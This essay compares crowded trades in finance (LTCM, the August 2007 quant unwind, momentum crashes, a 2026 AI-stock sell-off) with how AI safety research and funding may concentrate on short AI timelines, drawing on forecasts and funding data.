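MacKenzie accepts that the rush for safety took place but argues that the superportfolio also collapsed, which sometimes moved prices the other way. Price moves of that kind would be the best evidence for his account, because a rush for safety can't explain them. Much of his evidence that others imitated LTCM comes from interviews. Meriwether and his partner Eric Rosenfeld had an obvious interest in blaming their imitators for much of the damage. But traders with no connection to LTCM also told him about the shared positions, and one called LTCM's positions "consensus trades".

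### August 2007

Nine years later, something similar happened in a market that should have been much safer. In the summer of 2007, investors were losing money on US subprime mortgages, home loans to risky borrowers. Two Bear Stearns funds collapsed in June. In July the hedge fund Sowood Capital Management lost over half its value and sold its portfolio to Citadel. The stock market hardly reacted, apart from bank and other financial shares.

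In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in the world reported record losses on shares. Highbridge's Statistical Opportunities fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August. Tykhe Capital's largest fund lost about 20%, and Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost more than 30% in a week. Nearly all the funds in trouble were quantitative, meaning they used computer models to choose shares. They held long/short portfolios, so a fall in the whole market shouldn't have hurt them, and the market barely moved on 7 and 8 August anyway. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed the usual bell curve, even one such move would practically never happen, so the risk models were missing something important.

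Khandani and Lo think quantitative funds lost money in August 2007 because other funds held similar portfolios. Their "unwind hypothesis" is that one or more large funds or bank trading desks suddenly closed out a long/short portfolio of shares, probably to raise cash or reduce borrowing after losses on other investments. A fund does this by selling the shares it owns and buying back the ones it has sold short. The shares it sells fall and the ones it buys back rise, so every fund with a similar portfolio loses on both sides, even though the index barely moves. Those funds then cut their own positions, which caused further losses.

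### How Khandani and Lo pieced it together

Hedge funds don't publish their trades, so Khandani and Lo had to work from public data. In their second paper on the episode, from November 2008, they took the 1,500 companies in a broad US share index and built five simple portfolios of the kind that quantitative funds were likely to hold. Three held shares that were cheap relative to the company's book value, earnings or cash flow. The other two held shares in companies whose share price or earnings had recently been rising. Each portfolio consisted of the top tenth of its ranking, with the bottom tenth sold short.

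The three portfolios of cheap shares fell gradually from the start of July. Khandani and Lo point out that investors may simply have changed their minds about such companies, so they also looked at how heavily people traded each share. If funds were getting rid of these portfolios, trading should have risen much more in the shares at the top and bottom of each ranking than in those in the middle, and from late July it did. In early August a share's position in the five rankings explained more than 10% of the variation in trading, against less than 5% at any time before July. Most of the variation still had other causes, but the timing is hard to explain by a change of opinion about cheap companies.

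To find out exactly when the selling took place, Khandani and Lo used records of about 805 million trades between July and September. They ran a simpler version of their contrarian strategy that traded every five minutes, as a stand-in for a market-maker. A market-maker earns money by buying from people in a hurry to sell and selling to people in a hurry to buy. Like a market-maker, the strategy loses money if a large seller keeps pushing prices in the same direction.

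In late July the strategy earned about 0.05% on an average five-minute trade. On 1 August it still made money overall, but it lost money on the shares ranked highest and lowest by book value and by earnings growth. Intraday prices show that the disturbance started at 10:45 and ended at about 11:30. Khandani and Lo interpret this as a first, small unwind. A larger one began when the market opened on 6 August and lasted until about 13:00. That day the strategy lost money overall for the first time in their sample, and the worst losses were in financial companies. In their first paper, which used only daily data, they had dated the unwind to 7 and 8 August.

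The heaviest losses came on 8 August. The simulated market-maker lost an average of 0.19% every five minutes, with losses in every industry and every size of company. Yet for four of the five portfolios, the pattern of trading wasn't very different from earlier in the week, so increased selling doesn't explain the change well. Khandani and Lo suggest that buyers disappeared. By 2007 hedge funds did much of the market-making in US shares, and unlike the exchanges' official market-makers, they could stop whenever they liked. They probably stopped after two days of losses.

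The claim that market-makers withdrew on 8 August is the weakest part of the reconstruction. If they did, price impact should have jumped that day. Khandani and Lo's measure of price impact had been high since late July, but the further jump they cite came only on 10 August. By the same measure, a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved a share's price as much as a $353,000 trade had on 2 July. Much of that gap comes from the formula, which uses the logarithm of the trade's size, so a 50% rise in the estimated coefficient becomes a 70-fold difference in dollars.

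Prices reversed on Friday, 10 August, and all five portfolios recovered nearly everything they had lost since Monday morning. Khandani and Lo offer two reasons, which may both be true: the fund that set off the losses had finished selling, and new money came in to buy the bargains. The reversal is also some of the best evidence for the unwind hypothesis, because if investors had learned something bad about these companies, there would have been no reason for their shares to recover within days. Pedersen uses the same fortnight to illustrate a run for the exit, and plots the return of a long/short portfolio next to the path that a model of such a run predicts.

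Nobody outside the funds knows who started the selling in August 2007, or why. A bank with mortgage losses may have sold its shares because they were the easiest assets to sell. Or several managers may have sensibly decided to borrow less because markets looked risky that summer, without realising how many others held the same portfolio. Khandani and Lo call their conclusions "indirect, tentative, and speculative" because they had no access to the funds' trading records. In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry already knew the answer, but a year later they doubted this, because those people might have seen only their own part of the events.

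### What it took

In both crises, diversification didn't protect the funds because they held the same positions. LTCM had reportedly made more than 60,000 trades, and the quantitative funds typically held shares in several hundred companies at a time. Spreading money this widely protects a fund if one company fails. But when every fund does it using similar methods, each ends up owning some of what the others own, and one large seller can hurt them all.

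The quantitative funds had also borrowed, though not always to an extreme degree. Khandani and Lo report that such funds commonly had gross leverage of between 4 and 10. With leverage of 8, a fund holding Khandani and Lo's portfolio of shares priced low relative to book value would have lost 24% of its capital between 1 and 7 August. With leverage of 2, it would have lost about 6%, which wouldn't have worried a lender much.

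The funds needed to sell more than the markets could easily absorb. Some of LTCM's derivatives rarely traded even in normal times. Large US shares are among the easiest assets in the world to sell, and by early 2007 they were even easier to trade than five years earlier, partly because hedge funds were acting as market-makers. But those hedge funds withdrew when other funds needed them. Funds that used ordinary trading days to estimate how fast they could sell would have been far too optimistic.

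Finally, hardly anyone knew how crowded the trade was. LTCM's lenders each saw little beyond their own dealings with the fund, and they accepted this because of its reputation and the business it brought them. In 2007, managers knew they had competitors but not how much those competitors held or had borrowed. This ignorance does harm mainly before the selling starts, when funds decide how large a position to take. Once the selling has started, knowing about the crowd can make things worse, as in Pedersen's example of the two funds, where the second fund sells because it has heard about the first.

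A fund that could hold its positions through the losses did much better than one that had to sell. Suppose the fund with gross leverage of 8 started August with $100 million and had lost $24 million by the 7th. If it kept its positions until prices returned to their earlier levels, it recovered the full $24 million. If it sold enough to bring its gross leverage back down to 8, it recovered only about $18 million, and if a frightened manager or lender cut its leverage to 4, it recovered about $9 million. Khandani and Lo report that many funds reduced their positions during the week and missed part of the rebound.

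Traders who had cash when others were selling did best. In Khandani and Lo's simulation, someone who bought the biggest losers of 8 August, sold the biggest winners short and held both for five days would have made 8.2% with gross leverage of only 2. The same trade using the losers and winners of 6 August would have been down about 1.8% after two days and up 3.4% after five. With gross leverage of 8, that early loss would have been about 7% of capital, when lenders were nervous and nobody could be sure the selling would stop on Friday.

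## Momentum crashes and how far crowding explains them

Two of the five portfolios that Khandani and Lo used to study August 2007 followed forms of momentum, the strategy of buying recent winners and short-selling recent losers. Momentum has lost far more in other months than it did that August. Its two worst months since 1927 came in the summer of 1932, when hardly any professional investors could have been following it.

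### Why the losers rise most

*Momentum Crashes* (Daniel and Moskowitz, 2014) simulated a momentum strategy on US shares from 1927 to 2013. Each month, the strategy ranked shares by their returns over the past year, leaving out the latest month because shares tend to reverse briefly after a large move. It bought the top tenth and sold short the bottom tenth, with more money in larger companies. The winners earned an average of 15.3% a year more than Treasury bills and the losers 2.5% less, so the portfolio made almost 18% a year before trading costs.

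These gains came with occasional enormous losses, which Daniel and Moskowitz call crashes.

| Period | Losers (sold short) | Winners (owned) | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 1932 | +232% | +32% | +82% |
| March–May 2009 | +163% | +8% | +26% |

The winners rose both times, but momentum investors lost money because the shares they had sold short rose far more. The portfolio lost 61% in July 1932 and another 74% in August. Someone who started with $100, and each month bought winners and shorted losers in amounts each equal to the money they had left, would have had about $10 at the end of August.

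Part of the reason is that the ranking picks different kinds of companies after a market fall than after a rise. When the market falls, the shares that drop furthest are mostly those that react strongly to it, while those that hold up mostly react less. In early March 2009 the losers included Citigroup, Ford and General Motors, and the winners included AutoZone, which sells car parts. If the market then recovers, a momentum investor owns the shares that react least and has sold short the ones that react most.

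Debt makes the losers react even more strongly. Suppose a company has assets worth $100 million and debts of $60 million, which leaves $40 million for its shareholders. A crisis cuts the assets to $66 million and the shares to $6 million, a fall of 85%. The losers of March 2009 were down 84% from their peaks on average. If the assets then rise by 10%, the shares more than double, to $12.6 million. If the assets fall further, the shareholders can lose only the remaining $6 million, because they don't have to repay the company's debts. An investor who shorts all the shares when they are worth $6 million can therefore make at most $6 million, but loses $6.6 million if the assets rise by 10% and $13.2 million if they rise by 20%.

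An option to buy a share has the same lopsided payoff. Its owner loses a small, fixed amount if the price stays low and gains a lot if it rises. A momentum investor after a market fall is like someone who has sold many such options and stands to lose a lot if the shares rise. The debt in this example belongs to the companies, so the investor faces this risk even without borrowing.

Daniel and Moskowitz found this pattern in months when the market was lower than it had been two years earlier. In those months, a 10% fall in the market tended to earn the momentum portfolio about 7%, while a 10% rise tended to cost it about 15%. In other months, the portfolio's sensitivity to rises and falls did not reliably differ. Investors couldn't easily have protected themselves by also buying the whole market. When Daniel and Moskowitz tested this, setting the size of the purchase by how the portfolio had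 reacted to the market over the previous two months, the protected portfolio did worse than the unprotected one between 1927 and 1939.

The explanation has gaps. Momentum in currencies and commodities crashes in a similar way, even though a currency has no shareholders or debts. Daniel and Moskowitz leave that question open. A market rebound also doesn't explain every crash. The market rose in all 15 of the worst months in their data, and in 14 of them it was lower than two years before. The exception is January 2001, the third worst, when momentum lost 49%. The market was 11% higher than two years before and rose by less than 4% that month. The highest sensitivity that Daniel and Moskowitz found among the losers was about five times the market's move, which would account for a loss of less than 20%.

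### What can happen without a crowd

Crowding is not needed to explain most of the 1932 momentum crash. Academics first documented momentum in US shares in 1993, and institutions held less than 5% of shares for most of the period before the late 1960s. Some private investors were surely chasing rising prices in 1932, but the losers would have risen more than the winners in the rebound even if nobody had been following the strategy. Daniel, Jagannathan and Kim make a similar case in *Tail Risk in Momentum Strategy Returns*, using a statistical model in which the market sometimes enters a turbulent state. In that state, the companies sold short have a lot of debt relative to the value of their shares, which makes a crash more likely. The paper attributes the crashes to this debt rather than to the number of people in the trade.

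An investor could therefore lose nearly everything in a rebound even if no one else used momentum. Crowding can make the losses worse in two ways. Before a crash, the crowd's buying may push winners above what they are worth, and its short selling may push losers below what they are worth. Once losses begin, short sellers may have to buy back the losers quickly, which may set off a loss spiral.

*Crowding and Tail Risk in Momentum Returns* (Barroso, Edelen and Karehnke, 2020) models how momentum traders could push prices too far. In the model, informed investors learn good news early and start buying. Momentum traders see the price rise and buy as well, without knowing how much of the rise comes from other momentum traders. A third group sells to both.

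Suppose the news is worth 12%, and the informed investors and the momentum traders each normally supply a third of the capital. In the table, the informed investors' share stays the same, and the momentum traders always assume the crowd is its normal size.

| Momentum traders' share of capital | Price rise before the news is public | Their return afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (normal) | 8% | +4% |
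| 50% | 16% | −4% |
| 60% | 40% | −28% |

When momentum traders' share of the capital rises from a third to half, their small gain becomes a small loss. At 60% the loss becomes a crash, because each purchase raises the price and the other momentum traders mistake the rise for more good news. Sensible traders would know that a 40% rise is more likely to come from other traders than from the news, and would hold back. Barroso and colleagues solve the model for traders who reason this way and find that crowding no longer produces crashes. So whether crowding causes crashes in theory depends on how carefully real traders allow for each other's trades.

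### Two ways to measure the crowd

In *Comomentum*, Lou and Polk (2022) inferred the size of the crowd from share prices. If many traders buy the same group of winners in the same weeks, those shares should move together more than their businesses explain. Lou and Polk took a year of weekly returns for the winners and the losers and removed the part due to the market, each share's industry, company size and whether the share was cheap. They then measured how closely each share still moved with the rest of its group, and called the average for the two groups "comomentum". From 1965 onwards it averaged 0.092 and ranged from 0.037 to 0.241, where 0 means no shared movement and 1 means perfect agreement.

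When comomentum was in the highest fifth of its range, momentum returned 12.7 percentage points less over the next year than when comomentum was in the lowest fifth, and another 13 points less in the year after that. This is consistent with crowded trading having pushed prices too far. Momentum returns after high comomentum were also more volatile and more prone to large losses.

Lou and Polk may not have removed every other reason shares move together, so they looked for cases where crowding should have no effect. Comomentum didn't predict returns from 1927 to 1964, when few institutions traded on momentum. After 1980, it predicted reversals much better for shares that institutions owned heavily.

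They also applied this method to value investing, which means buying shares that are cheap relative to measures such as a company's assets, and found that signs of a larger crowd came before higher returns. Their explanation is that buying a cheap share raises its price, which weakens the reason to buy more, while buying a rising share makes it rise further, which strengthens the reason. So a crowd of momentum traders is more likely to push prices too far than a crowd of value investors of the same size.

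Comomentum tended to be higher after the market had fallen and when it was volatile, conditions in which Daniel and Moskowitz would expect a crash anyway. Lou and Polk control for past market returns and volatility in many of their tests, and their main result barely changes without 2008 and 2009. But most of their evidence concerns returns over one or two years, and a portfolio can do badly over that period without crashing.

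Barroso and colleagues tested the link between crowding and crashes more directly. Large US institutions must report their holdings every quarter, and the researchers used these reports to identify institutions that persistently bought recent winners. They measured crowding in several ways, including the number of these institutions, their size and how heavily they traded.

A larger crowd predicted lower average returns from momentum, as Lou and Polk had found, but it generally came with lower volatility and fewer extreme losses. The institutions also tended to pull back when the risk of pushing prices too far was high, as the careful traders in the model do. Barroso and colleagues therefore reject the idea that crowding alone explains momentum crashes.

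They may have missed part of the crowd because, as Lou and Polk point out, researchers can't observe most investors' borrowing, short selling and derivatives. The lack of short-selling data is a serious gap because the losses in a momentum crash come mostly from the shares sold short. An institution that buys winners without borrowing or selling short is also unlikely to have to sell quickly, so a rise in the number of such institutions may be a poor measure of the danger from hedge funds.

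Barroso and colleagues also say that they did not study the combination of crowding and trouble borrowing, which Khandani and Lo blamed for August 2007. They cite *Crowded Trades and Tail Risk* (Brown, Howard and Lundblad, 2019) to support the idea that concentrated hedge fund positions make extreme losses worse when markets are already in distress. Both findings can be true, because a crowd may do little harm in ordinary months and still make a crash much worse once something else has started it.

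There is good evidence that crowding lowers momentum's later returns, since two quite different measures both show this effect, but much weaker evidence that crowding starts crashes.

### The crash of July 2026

An index of large US shares with strong momentum rose a record 44% in the second quarter of 2026. Stock-picking hedge funds made 18.4% in the same quarter, their best in Goldman Sachs's records, according to Nell Mackenzie of Reuters in *Hedge funds reap June gains by piling into short bets*. They did so partly by joining trades that already had momentum.

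Then July became the second-worst month for momentum in about 40 years, behind only April 2009, according to a Bank of America estimate reported in Hindustan Times' *The Sudden Unraveling of Wall Street's Momentum Trade*. Such rankings depend on how the analyst builds the portfolio; in Daniel and Moskowitz's data, January 2001 was worse than April 2009.

Share prices had been setting records, so there was no deep market fall to rebound from, unlike in 1932 and 2009. From the start of July to late August, the momentum index lost more than 9% while the S&P 500 gained 2.8%. The conditions look more like those of January 2001, which followed a boom in technology shares when momentum was popular and comomentum was high.

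There were also signs that a crowd was leaving. On 9 July CNA (2026) reported a Goldman note saying that stock pickers had "aggressively" left trades related to AI and that hedge funds' leverage was at its lowest in a year. Over the whole of July, the shares most popular with hedge funds fell further behind the S&P 500 than in any month for more than 20 years. But these were largely AI shares, so they would also have done badly if investors in general had lost enthusiasm for AI.

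Systematic (quantitative) funds lost money on 19 August for a different reason. Moderna and Merck had announced good news about a cancer vaccine, and biotech shares that many funds had sold short jumped. Moderna rose about 150% that month. Goldman told clients that 19 August was the worst day for systematic long/short funds in more than two years, and that about half of the losses came from momentum trades. The news would have hurt anyone short of Moderna. Funds may have added to the jump by rushing to buy the shares back, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

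### Funds that lost money together

Goldman also compares stock pickers and systematic funds with multi-strategy funds, which divide their money among many teams that trade separately. From the start of the Covid pandemic to the end of 2025, the three groups never all lost more than 0.8% on the same day. In 2026 they did so on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026). It happened again on 22 October, when the stock pickers lost 1.4%, the systematic funds 1.3% and the multi-strategy funds 1.9%, according to The Business Times' *Hedge funds log widest daily drawdown since Covid in stock rout*.

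More losses followed in November. The Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on the 5th, two days after the US midterm elections, according to cash.ch's *Marktchaos* (2026). Stock pickers lost 1.3%, multi-strategy funds 1.4% and technology-focused long/short funds more than 4%, according to Goldman estimates in The Business Times' *Tech sell-off wipes out hedge fund gains, prompting layoffs and risk cuts* (2026). Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff* reports that global hedge funds lost over 3% in the week to 20 November, their worst week since April 2025. Hedge funds' bets on momentum shares had reached a multiyear high in June, but by 23 November the funds were, on balance, betting against those shares.

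The three groups of funds choose their investments in very different ways, but they all held AI-related investments. Goldman's researchers called this shared exposure "One Big Trade". Almost 85% of the stock pickers' excess returns in the first half of the year came from AI-related positions, according to Hindustan Times' *The Month That Rocked the AI Trade and Rewired Wall Street*. Bruno Schneller of Erlen Capital Management told Reuters that much of the industry had been "trading the same underlying theme, even when portfolios look very different on paper".

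The multi-strategy funds are the most surprising case, because their design depends on teams making unrelated bets. Hindustan Times' *Lessons from a miserable month for hedge funds* gives two reasons why this failed. First, the ten largest such funds control about $2.2 trillion of gross assets, and it is hard to find enough unrelated investments for that much money. Second, AI affects the prices of things that seem unrelated to it. A team that trades copper doesn't balance one that owns data-centre companies if demand for copper depends on how many data centres get built. A manager who counted only the teams, or the different securities they hold, could miss this connection.

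Strict loss limits then made the teams sell at similar times. Many of these funds require a team to start selling after a loss of 5%, and may close the team down after 7.5%. The limits protect each fund from a single bad team, but they work poorly when most teams at most funds are losing money on the same trade.

Funds with a shared theme can lose money together without selling anything, so crowding explains part of the losses only if the funds' own trades moved prices. Hedge funds did sell in October. Goldman's clients were net sellers of a basket of about 100 AI shares on five consecutive trading days, from the 8th to the 14th. But the market fell much further on 5 November, when funds sold less than they had on six days in October.

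Price movements after a sell-off also help show whether the selling was forced. In August 2007, the quick recovery suggested that it was. According to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds turn bearish on momentum stocks as AI selloff deepens*, JPMorgan notes that when hedge funds have sold heavily in a falling market, prices have usually rebounded within a month, but no rebound had come by late November 2026. The longer prices stay down, the more likely it is that investors sold because they decided AI companies were worth less.

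## Why AI safety work gathers on short timelines, and how concentrated it is

Researchers who study momentum trading can estimate how crowded it is from institutions' reported holdings or from how shares move together. AI safety research has no equivalent records, so it is harder to estimate how many researchers focus on short timelines. Their reasons are easier to find, because people in the field have argued at length about whether to do so.

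### The case for short timelines

Replying to Ord's essay on timelines, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research accepts that people should spread their probabilities over many years, but he still thinks most of the field's talent should focus on short timelines. He puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. With these odds, short timelines would deserve a lot of attention even if they had no more scenario leverage than long ones, and Greenblatt thinks they have more.

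One reason safety work gathers on short timelines is that, if they are right, fewer people will have worked on the problem by the time it matters. By one estimate, the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, 600 of them in technical research. If it grows by 20% a year, its workers will do about 2,900 person-years of work in 2026 and 2027, and about 34,000 from 2026 through 2035. One person-year is then about 12 times as large a share of the total if full automation comes at the end of 2027 rather than the end of 2035. The larger share does more good only if each additional person-year achieves less than the one before.

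Researchers can also learn more from today's systems about AI that arrives soon than about AI that arrives later. If transformative AI comes in 2028, one of the current leading companies will probably develop it, using methods that researchers can already study. Oscar Delaney, an AI governance researcher who has listed considerations on both sides, points out that it is much less clear what to do now if AI first goes through a long slump and then advances by some method other than language models. Early work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend, faced a similar problem. By 2023, many people in the field thought most of that work was unlikely to prove useful, largely because researchers had been forced to guess what advanced AI would be like.

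Early arrival may also be more dangerous. Forethought expects AI to improve faster after full automation if automation comes soon, which would give institutions less time to react. Rapid progress would also undermine the common safety plan of using trusted, weaker AI systems to monitor stronger ones. Delaney notes that someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall may still find most of the danger in the early scenarios. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving within a few years, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance of arriving later, with a 3% risk. The early scenario contributes 4 percentage points of risk and the later one 2.4, so the less likely scenario accounts for over 60% of the danger.

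People who think catastrophe is very likely can start from the same premise and end up favouring long timelines. Delaney mentions a model in which effort moves the chance of success, p, along an S-shaped curve, so a little extra effort raises p in proportion to p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when p is 50% but only 0.0475 when p is 5%, so the same effort achieves about five times as much when the odds are even. If early arrival leaves almost no hope, it may be better to work on scenarios where AI takes longer. The premise is also open to doubt. Forethought suggests that current AI might be unusually safe, because it learns from human writing and so picks up a good understanding of human values before developers train it to behave well.

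One argument for focusing on short timelines is that work for them has to happen now, while work for long timelines can often wait. This argument doesn't depend on any estimate of risk. Suppose AI will arrive in either 10 or 20 years, with equal probability, and 500 people work on safety throughout. If AI hasn't arrived after 10 years, all 500 will spend the second decade preparing for the later date. So to give both dates the same total amount of work, all 500 must spend the first decade preparing for the earlier one. The argument fails for projects whose steps must happen in order and take the full 20 years, such as building a movement and, Delaney adds, some international agreements.

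Greenblatt has two more reasons. He expects most short-timeline work to remain useful if AI development takes longer, and he thinks people reason better about a concrete, near-term situation than about a distant one.

### The case for longer timelines

Ord agrees that scenarios in which AI arrives early deserve more weight than their probability alone would give them, but he worries that people dismiss slow projects too quickly. He thinks a book needs about five years from first plan to real influence. Since he sees a one in five chance of transformative AI in that time, the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have. It would keep only half using Greenblatt's odds, with full automation of AI research as the deadline.

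Slow projects can make up for such losses if their results are valuable enough. Ord recalls that ten years ago he didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord guesses that if someone's best option before considering timelines takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they consider them. He concedes that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

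Delaney adds that many people in the field are early in their careers and will have more influence in ten years. Anyone who thinks the current US administration is unlikely to regulate AI also has a reason to plan for a later one.

The philosopher William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, who wrote Forethought's note, think the answer depends on what the work is for. The value of work to prevent an AI takeover is the reduction in the probability of takeover multiplied by the value of the future that humanity would then have. Most arguments about scenario leverage include only the first factor. To estimate the second, MacAskill and Taylor each multiplied the chances of avoiding four failures, such as a handful of people seizing control of nearly all resources. A score of 1 would mean that a future close to the best possible was certain.

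| Full automation of AI research by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.16 | 0.043 |

(The note gives Taylor's result for 2045 as 0.14, but her four probabilities multiply to 0.157.)

On these estimates, preventing a takeover is worth roughly 30% to 50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Leaving aside how likely each scenario is, a researcher who could lower takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore focus on the 2027 one only if they could lower the risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced people who can start immediately may well be able to do this. They doubt that funders can, because it takes time to find good uses for large sums. They estimate that scenario leverage for preventing takeover is highest for timelines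 of 2 to 10 years, towards the short end for researchers and the long end for funders.

MacAskill and Taylor favour focusing on timelines of more than 10 years for work that aims to improve the future only if humanity avoids a takeover. They expect humanity to be more likely to avoid one if AI arrives later.

The numbers in the table are guesses about how well civilisation will turn out, and the two sets differ by a factor of about four. MacAskill and Taylor say that on another day they might have ranked 2027 first. They consider the formula more important than the estimates, and the formula shows that higher takeover risk isn't enough to give short timelines more scenario leverage.

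Their view is also closer to Greenblatt's than the title of their note suggests. They think that researchers like him should probably focus on takeover in the near term. Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the objection that much of the field's work should go into improving the future and that such work does more good on longer timelines, though he tentatively rejects both claims. The two sides still disagree about how much of the field's effort should go to each aim and how much extra weight early arrival deserves.

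A staff member at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, calculated how much difference that extra weight makes. The calculation starts from Greenblatt's rough view of when people will make the most important decisions about AI. To allow for scenario leverage, it then multiplies the weight on the period before 2029 by 3 and the weight on the period after 2036 by one third. The last row of the table repeats the calculation with milder multipliers.

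| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's view of when decisions matter | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Multiplied by 3, 1, 1 and 1/3 | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| Multiplied by 1.5, 1, 1 and 2/3 | 24% | 27% | 21% | 28% |

The years before 2029 matter most by a wide margin under the first set of multipliers, but no period stands out under the milder set. The first set comes from a 2024 survey inside Coefficient Giving on a slightly different question, and the person who used it says the multipliers may be completely wrong.

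### How wide the forecasts are

Forecasts of transformative AI made within the field in 2026 vary widely, so a shared expectation that it will arrive by 2028 wouldn't explain a field-wide focus on that date. One of these forecasts comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years.

| Forecaster | Event | Even odds by | Range |
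|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | AI fully automates AI research and development | Early 2031 | 25% chance by late 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% chance that it falls between 2027 and some time after 2050 |
| Ord | AI could take over the world if its aims conflicted with ours, and is doubling the rate of progress | 2038 | 80% chance that it falls between about 2029 and 2126 |

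Part of the gap between Greenblatt and Ord may come from their definitions, since AI could automate AI research some time before it doubled the rate of progress in everything else. But each forecaster is also very uncertain about when any single event will happen. Even Kokotajlo, who is famous for expecting AI soon, puts more than a third of his probability after January 2033. His 80% range for superintelligence runs from 2027 to 2195.

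Leaders in the field don't seem to expect AI much sooner. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, 59 attendees gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence. Their median answer was 2033, seven years after the survey. If their organisations still work mainly on the next two or three years, it is probably because they accept the argument about scenario leverage.

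### What anyone has counted

In January 2026 Ord argued that effective altruists were giving too little weight to longer timelines, and that people in AI safety might be too. In a comment on Tremlett's Effective Altruism Forum thread *Propose a debate topic* (2026), he wrote that the hedge against early AI was "less of a hedge and more of a full-on bet", but he gave no figures. In his March essay he said only that he suspected such a bet, because he sees many more pleas for work on very short timelines than on long ones. Such pleas are a poor measure of what people are working on, because someone who thinks short-timeline work is scarce has good reason to plead for it.

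Other observers have different impressions. One reader of Ord's essay replied that the field was hedging badly against AI arriving early. This reader thinks many researchers study problems other than alignment as if they had decades, and that their reports almost never address how to solve those problems if AI came soon. The Coefficient Giving employee who made the calculation above suspects, but isn't sure, that the field's actual division of effort is close to the second row of that table. Delaney suggests that someone should analyse how much effort goes to each timeline, but apparently nobody has published such an analysis.

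Existing counts sort the work by topic or cause and don't show which timelines people have in mind. The estimate of 1,100 workers divides technical research by topic, and its largest categories are miscellaneous work, the safety of large language models, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants by cause and reports that 86% of the money went to AI. A researcher counted under interpretability might be trying to inspect next year's models or to found a science that matures in 2040.

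Much AI safety work is hard to classify by timeline, even in a careful count. *Enough about AI timelines* argues that most changes in forecasts shouldn't affect anyone whose project is already strong. If that is right, much of the field's work doesn't belong to any particular timeline. Training programmes are just as hard to classify. Forethought considers outreach to students much less valuable if AI research is automated in 2027, but a short course for experienced engineers could produce a useful researcher within months.

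Funding by source is easier to measure, and it is heavily concentrated. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, lists about $566 million of philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025 in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026, updated 1 November). Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided $409 million of that, or 72%. For 2026, Manifund expects Coefficient Giving to provide $1 billion of about $1.85 billion, or 54%.

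These shares are rough. The bulletin covers philanthropy, so it leaves out what AI companies and governments spend, and it counts some money twice when one funder gives to another. The 2026 share is lower in large part because the total includes $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by 1 November. Without that money, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62%.

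Some other funders depend on the same donors as Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Manifund, Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform. The decisions are less concentrated than the money, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund relied on twelve part-time recommenders to choose its grants.

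None of this shows that the money goes to short timelines. Coefficient Giving gave the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million for three years of general support, and a new German fund plans to spend €50 million over three to seven years. A dominant funder could put everything into projects for the 2040s. The evidence for concentration on short timelines consists of the impressions of a few well-informed people, who disagree with one another.

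### Independent agreement, deference and a common funder

If a count found most of the field working on the assumption of short timelines, people might have reached that view independently, adopted it from someone they trust, or followed a funder's preferences. Traders with positions like LTCM's had also arrived at them partly by imitation and partly by their own analysis, and how they got there made little difference to their losses. How people reach a shared view matters more in research, because agreement among many people is strong evidence only if they would not all make the same mistake.

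The 59 answers from the summit can serve as an example. Suppose that everyone's errors are equally large on average and that any two people's errors have a correlation of r. The average of their answers is then as reliable as the average from

59 / (1 + 58r)

people whose errors have nothing in common. If r is 0.1, the 59 answers are worth about 9 independent ones. If r is 0.5, they are worth only 2. Nobody has measured r, and it would be above zero even if the respondents never spoke to each other, because they all read about the same AI models.

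The Coefficient Giving employee says he more or less defers to Greenblatt on when AI will reach a given level of ability. To limit the harm from such deference, Greenblatt publicly gives probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring to anyone, so that people who adopt them aren't copying views he took from others. But he admits that he can't fully separate his own views from other people's, because he formed his by talking to many people.

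*AI 2027* is a more visible example. According to one of its authors, they chose 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing, and the scenario was meant to represent his view rather than an average of theirs. His co-author Eli Lifland's median was around 2031, so anyone who assumed that every author expected AI in 2027 was mistaken.

Timelines have also shortened among people who mostly don't work in AI safety, which suggests that the shift is not only deference within the field. Between 2022 and 2023, the timelines of AI researchers who presented at leading conferences became about 30% shorter. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast fell from about 50 years to about 5 over a five-year period. These people may still read AI safety arguments. Their forecasts support the view that AI is coming sooner than people used to think, but they aren't evidence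 about whether work on short timelines does more good.

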